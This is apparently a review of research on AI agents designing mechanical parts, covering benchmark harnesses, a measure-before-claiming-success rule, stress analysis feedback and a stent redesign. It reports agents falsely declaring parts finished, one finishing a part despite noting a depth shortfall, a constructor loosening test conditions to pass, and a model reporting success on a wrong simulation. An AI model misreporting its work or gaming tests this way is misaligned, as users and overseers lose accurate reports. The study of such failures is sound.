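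The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the full harness. Its agents worked with the same lists of tests that the final evaluation used. In the first two settings, a separate agent had to work out how to simulate each finished design, and any design it couldn't simulate counted as unsolved. Constructors could also adjust some operating conditions. After a wiper failed its motion tests, its constructor softened the speed control and extended the test from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, and the wiper then passed with its geometry unchanged. The rules allowed this because the required sweep and speed stayed the same.

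Even with the full harness, complex mechanisms remained difficult. Fable 5.1 did best, solving 32 of the 46, but only five of the 15 in the high-complexity group. Astra solved one of those 15, and neither Grok nor Kimi K3 solved any.

More attempts helped most when an agent could learn from earlier ones. In a further experiment, Grok made eight separate attempts at each of the 46 mechanisms in the full harness. Its average success rate was 35%, and it solved 24 mechanisms at least once. It would have solved about 45 if every mechanism had been equally hard and the attempts independent. When Grok could read the records of its earlier attempts, which showed the approaches that had already failed, it solved 36.

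### Measuring before claiming success

A much simpler harness can reduce false claims of success. Rodrigues and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7 Max each make 13 parts three times, for 156 attempts per condition. In one condition, the model wrote the code in a single reply. In another, it worked in the team's harness, which accepts a claim of success only after the agent has received measurements of its final version. These measurements did not include the grader's targets or verdicts.

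To test the measure-first rule separately, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the same feedback loop under an older rule, which let an agent submit new code and declare it finished in the same message:

| | No feedback | Feedback, old rule | Feedback, measure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| Silent failures | 14.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Completion claims that were true | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |

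Without feedback, the agents claimed success on 153 attempts and were wrong on 55. In 33 of those 55, the code had produced no valid solid, which a user would notice at once. The other 22 were silent failures. Under the measure-first rule, the agents claimed success on all 121 correct parts and on only five wrong ones.

Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rule rather than the feedback. Under the old rule, the overall success rate was the same as with no feedback, presumably because agents could finish without reading the measurements of their final code. The experiment shows that offering feedback isn't enough if the agent can skip it. But the rule also depends on the feedback, since it would achieve nothing if the harness had no measurements to send.

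The evidence for the rule is strongest for the accuracy of claims, where the difference is far too large to be chance. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5, but that drop is only marginally significant, and Qwen had slightly more of them under the new rule. Also, two models' old-rule runs took place three months after the runs they were compared with.

Even when a harness makes an agent look at a measurement, it can't make the agent act on it. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing with a hole 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The harness reported the depth, and the agent noted the shortfall in its final reply but still declared the part finished, with a stated confidence of 60%.

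More structure did not always help. In a third arrangement, the same model acted as planner, coder and checker, and the overall success rate was 61.5%, slightly below that of a single reply. About 96% of the parts that the checker approved were correct, but the checker also held back 11 correct parts. Most of the failed attempts never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that this was because the coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw error messages.

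The better models needed the harness less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 90% of its parts correctly in a single reply and 100% under the measure-first rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 46% to 62%. The parts were common and had simple shapes, so these figures don't apply to harder designs.

### Feedback about strength

A part can have all the right dimensions and still break. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. The input specifies the available space, the fixed supports and the forces. One agent plans the part, a second writes the code, a third reviews the shape, and a fourth runs the analysis and sends its findings back. The agents can read the results of the physical checks but can't alter them.

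The target was a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently, divided by the highest stress in the part. With the analysis switched on, 49 of 83 designs (59%) fell in this range. When the agents received only visual feedback, which shows whether the parts connect but reveals little about the stress inside them, 6 of 27 (22%) did. Most of the other 21 were stronger than necessary.

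The same kind of analysis supplied both the feedback and the score, so the experiment shows that agents can steer a design towards a measured target, but not how the parts would behave in a testing machine. The safety factor was also only one of the requirements, and 86% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs extended outside the permitted space, compared with 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

### Redesigning a stent in 15 simulations

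Improving a part that is already at its limits is harder for an agent than designing one from scratch, which allows a lot of freedom. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent, its zigzag struts bend at 60 points called crowns, and too much strain there damages the metal.

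Astra had to lower the 90th percentile of the strain in the crowns, which it could do only by relieving nearly all of them. The new stent also had to be as wide inside after expansion as the original, be no shorter and use no more metal, within small tolerances. The original was exactly at two of these limits. Astra could set about 1,650 values, from the width of all the struts to small bumps on the edge of one crown. It had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original stent. After each round it received the strain in every crown, and it could analyse the full results with its own code.

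Astra lowered the objective by 32% while staying within the limits. The model calls cost $19.44. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt and simulated practically identical designs, the scores differed by at most about 2%, so the way the computer divided up the part does not explain the improvement.

The search was smaller than it sounds from the figure of 1,650 values, because in most designs Astra gave whole groups of crowns the same shape, which takes only 27 to 40 values to describe. An engineer would usually have to simplify the problem like this before using a conventional optimiser, but here the model did it.

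An outside check tested an earlier Astra design that had lowered the objective by 25%. It used a more detailed simulation, which also covered squeezing the stent onto the balloon and the growth of damage. In this simulation, strain fell by 14%, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original. However, the share of the metal with damage above a critical level rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, and squeezing the stent took about 16% more force. The objective covered neither of these, so the increases didn't affect the design's score.

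### Did the model use the results?

Starostina and colleagues tested whether Astra used the simulation results to work out how to improve the stent, or only to pick the best of the guesses it made from general knowledge. They replayed the run up to a certain round, then had Astra continue twice from the real results and twice from results shuffled among crowns of the same kind. The shuffled numbers still looked plausible, but the highest strains were in the wrong places.

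In the first of two such tests, Astra predicted which crowns would be the most strained in its next designs. With real results, 12 of its 18 predictions were among the five crowns that had been most strained in the simulation. With shuffled results, only one was, while 14 were among the five that the shuffled numbers falsely showed as most strained. In the second test, near the end of the run, Astra aimed changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations with real results and in neither with shuffled results.

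This is good evidence that Astra read the results, although there were only two continuations of each kind and nobody simulated their designs. The evidence is weaker for the largest changes, because Astra's design changes in the first test mostly addressed problems that the shuffle had left intact, such as a broken limit on shortening.

General knowledge was also essential. Three quarters of the improvement came from the first round of designs, which Astra based on the results for the original stent alone. In a separate trial, Astra received the same numbers without any explanation of the physics, and it moved a link away from one of the points that held the stent in place in the simulation. This avoided a quirk of the set-up but did not improve the design.

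### Comparison with optimisers

Conventional optimisers also propose a design, read the result and try again. Tosca, a commercial program, adjusts a part's shape by moving points on its surface. With the same number of simulations, starting from the original stent, it lowered the objective by 10% and then stopped improving. When it started from a design that Astra had proposed in a single call, it lowered the objective to 20% below the original stent's value. Tosca refined shapes well, but it couldn't change proportions such as strut length.

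Tosca was also at a disadvantage, because it optimised stress on the surface and its optimisation did not include two of the limits. Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get better results from it with a different set-up. On Tosca's own example problem, a plate with a hole, four language models beat it in nine of 12 runs.

The models' advantage shrank when there were few values to adjust. On a single crown with four adjustable values, Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial, lowered the strain by 9% to 15%. Language models that used their full budget lowered it by 10% to 22%. Only one of the six models met the standard set in advance, which was to do better than the typical Bayesian run in at least two of its three sessions.

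### What people still had to set up

The $19 covers neither the simulations nor the human work that made them possible. People wrote the simulation, decided how to summarise its results, and chose the objective and limits. They also listed the values Astra could change and their permitted ranges, and every new part would need its own list. During earlier trial sessions, they extended the list when Astra's requested changes weren't possible with the existing values.

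Starostina and colleagues chose not to let Astra set up the simulation. They had tried having six models write the set-up for a bar whose best design was already known. Five usually produced a working study, but the weakest accepted simulations that ran without errors while measuring the wrong thing, and then reported success. This kind of error is worse than a wrong part because it affects every later design.

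FunCADBench hands over more of this work. Its lists of tests are fixed for the 46 standard mechanisms, but for a new request the constructor drafts the list and another agent reviews it. One such request, for a machine that gives access to a cup, led to a working 3D-printed prototype. This single example doesn't show how often agents would draft a complete list.

### Credit to the model or the system

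One objection to all these results is that the success belongs to the system, not the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart.

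Comparisons like this usually rest on one run per harness, but scores vary even between runs of the same setup. To measure that variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard problems, the median share of problems whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one.

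No harness was consistently the best. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than a minimal harness with one DeepSeek model, but 9 points lower with one Qwen model on a larger set of problems. It did not continue the Qwen model's replies when they reached the length limit. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model and harness, also concludes that a harness's value depends on both the model and the task.

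Better models may also depend less on a particular harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects coding scores that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The two groups included different harnesses, which could explain part of the narrowing. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that the strongest models gain little from a complex harness, and suggests that very weak models may not be able to use one.

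These small effects are compatible with the large ones in mechanical design. All three harnesses that Liu and Han compared already let an agent run its code and read the results, so switching between them mostly changes prompts, tools and how much history the agent keeps. The FunCADBench harness and the measure-first rule probably matter more because they change whether the agent learns how its design performs before it stops.

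The model also makes a large difference within one harness. In the full FunCADBench harness, Fable 5.1 solved 32 mechanisms and Kimi K3 solved 14. The ideas for wider gripper pads and longer stent struts came from the models, not from a simulator. The harness did not change how the models produce text, so token-by-token generation can't be why Astra solved only one mechanism when given only the requirements.

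The usual reply to the objection is that human engineers rely on tools too. As Starostina and colleagues describe it, engineers improve a part by simulating it, reading the results and changing the design, and nobody credits the simulator with the improvement. For someone who needs a working part, the performance of the whole system matters most.

But engineers also decide what to simulate and notice when a test leaves something out. The FunCADBench agents in the most similar position had a simulator and could choose their own tests, and they solved 8 and 10 of the 46 mechanisms. A fair comparison would give human engineers the same requests, simulator and three hours, but none of these studies did that.
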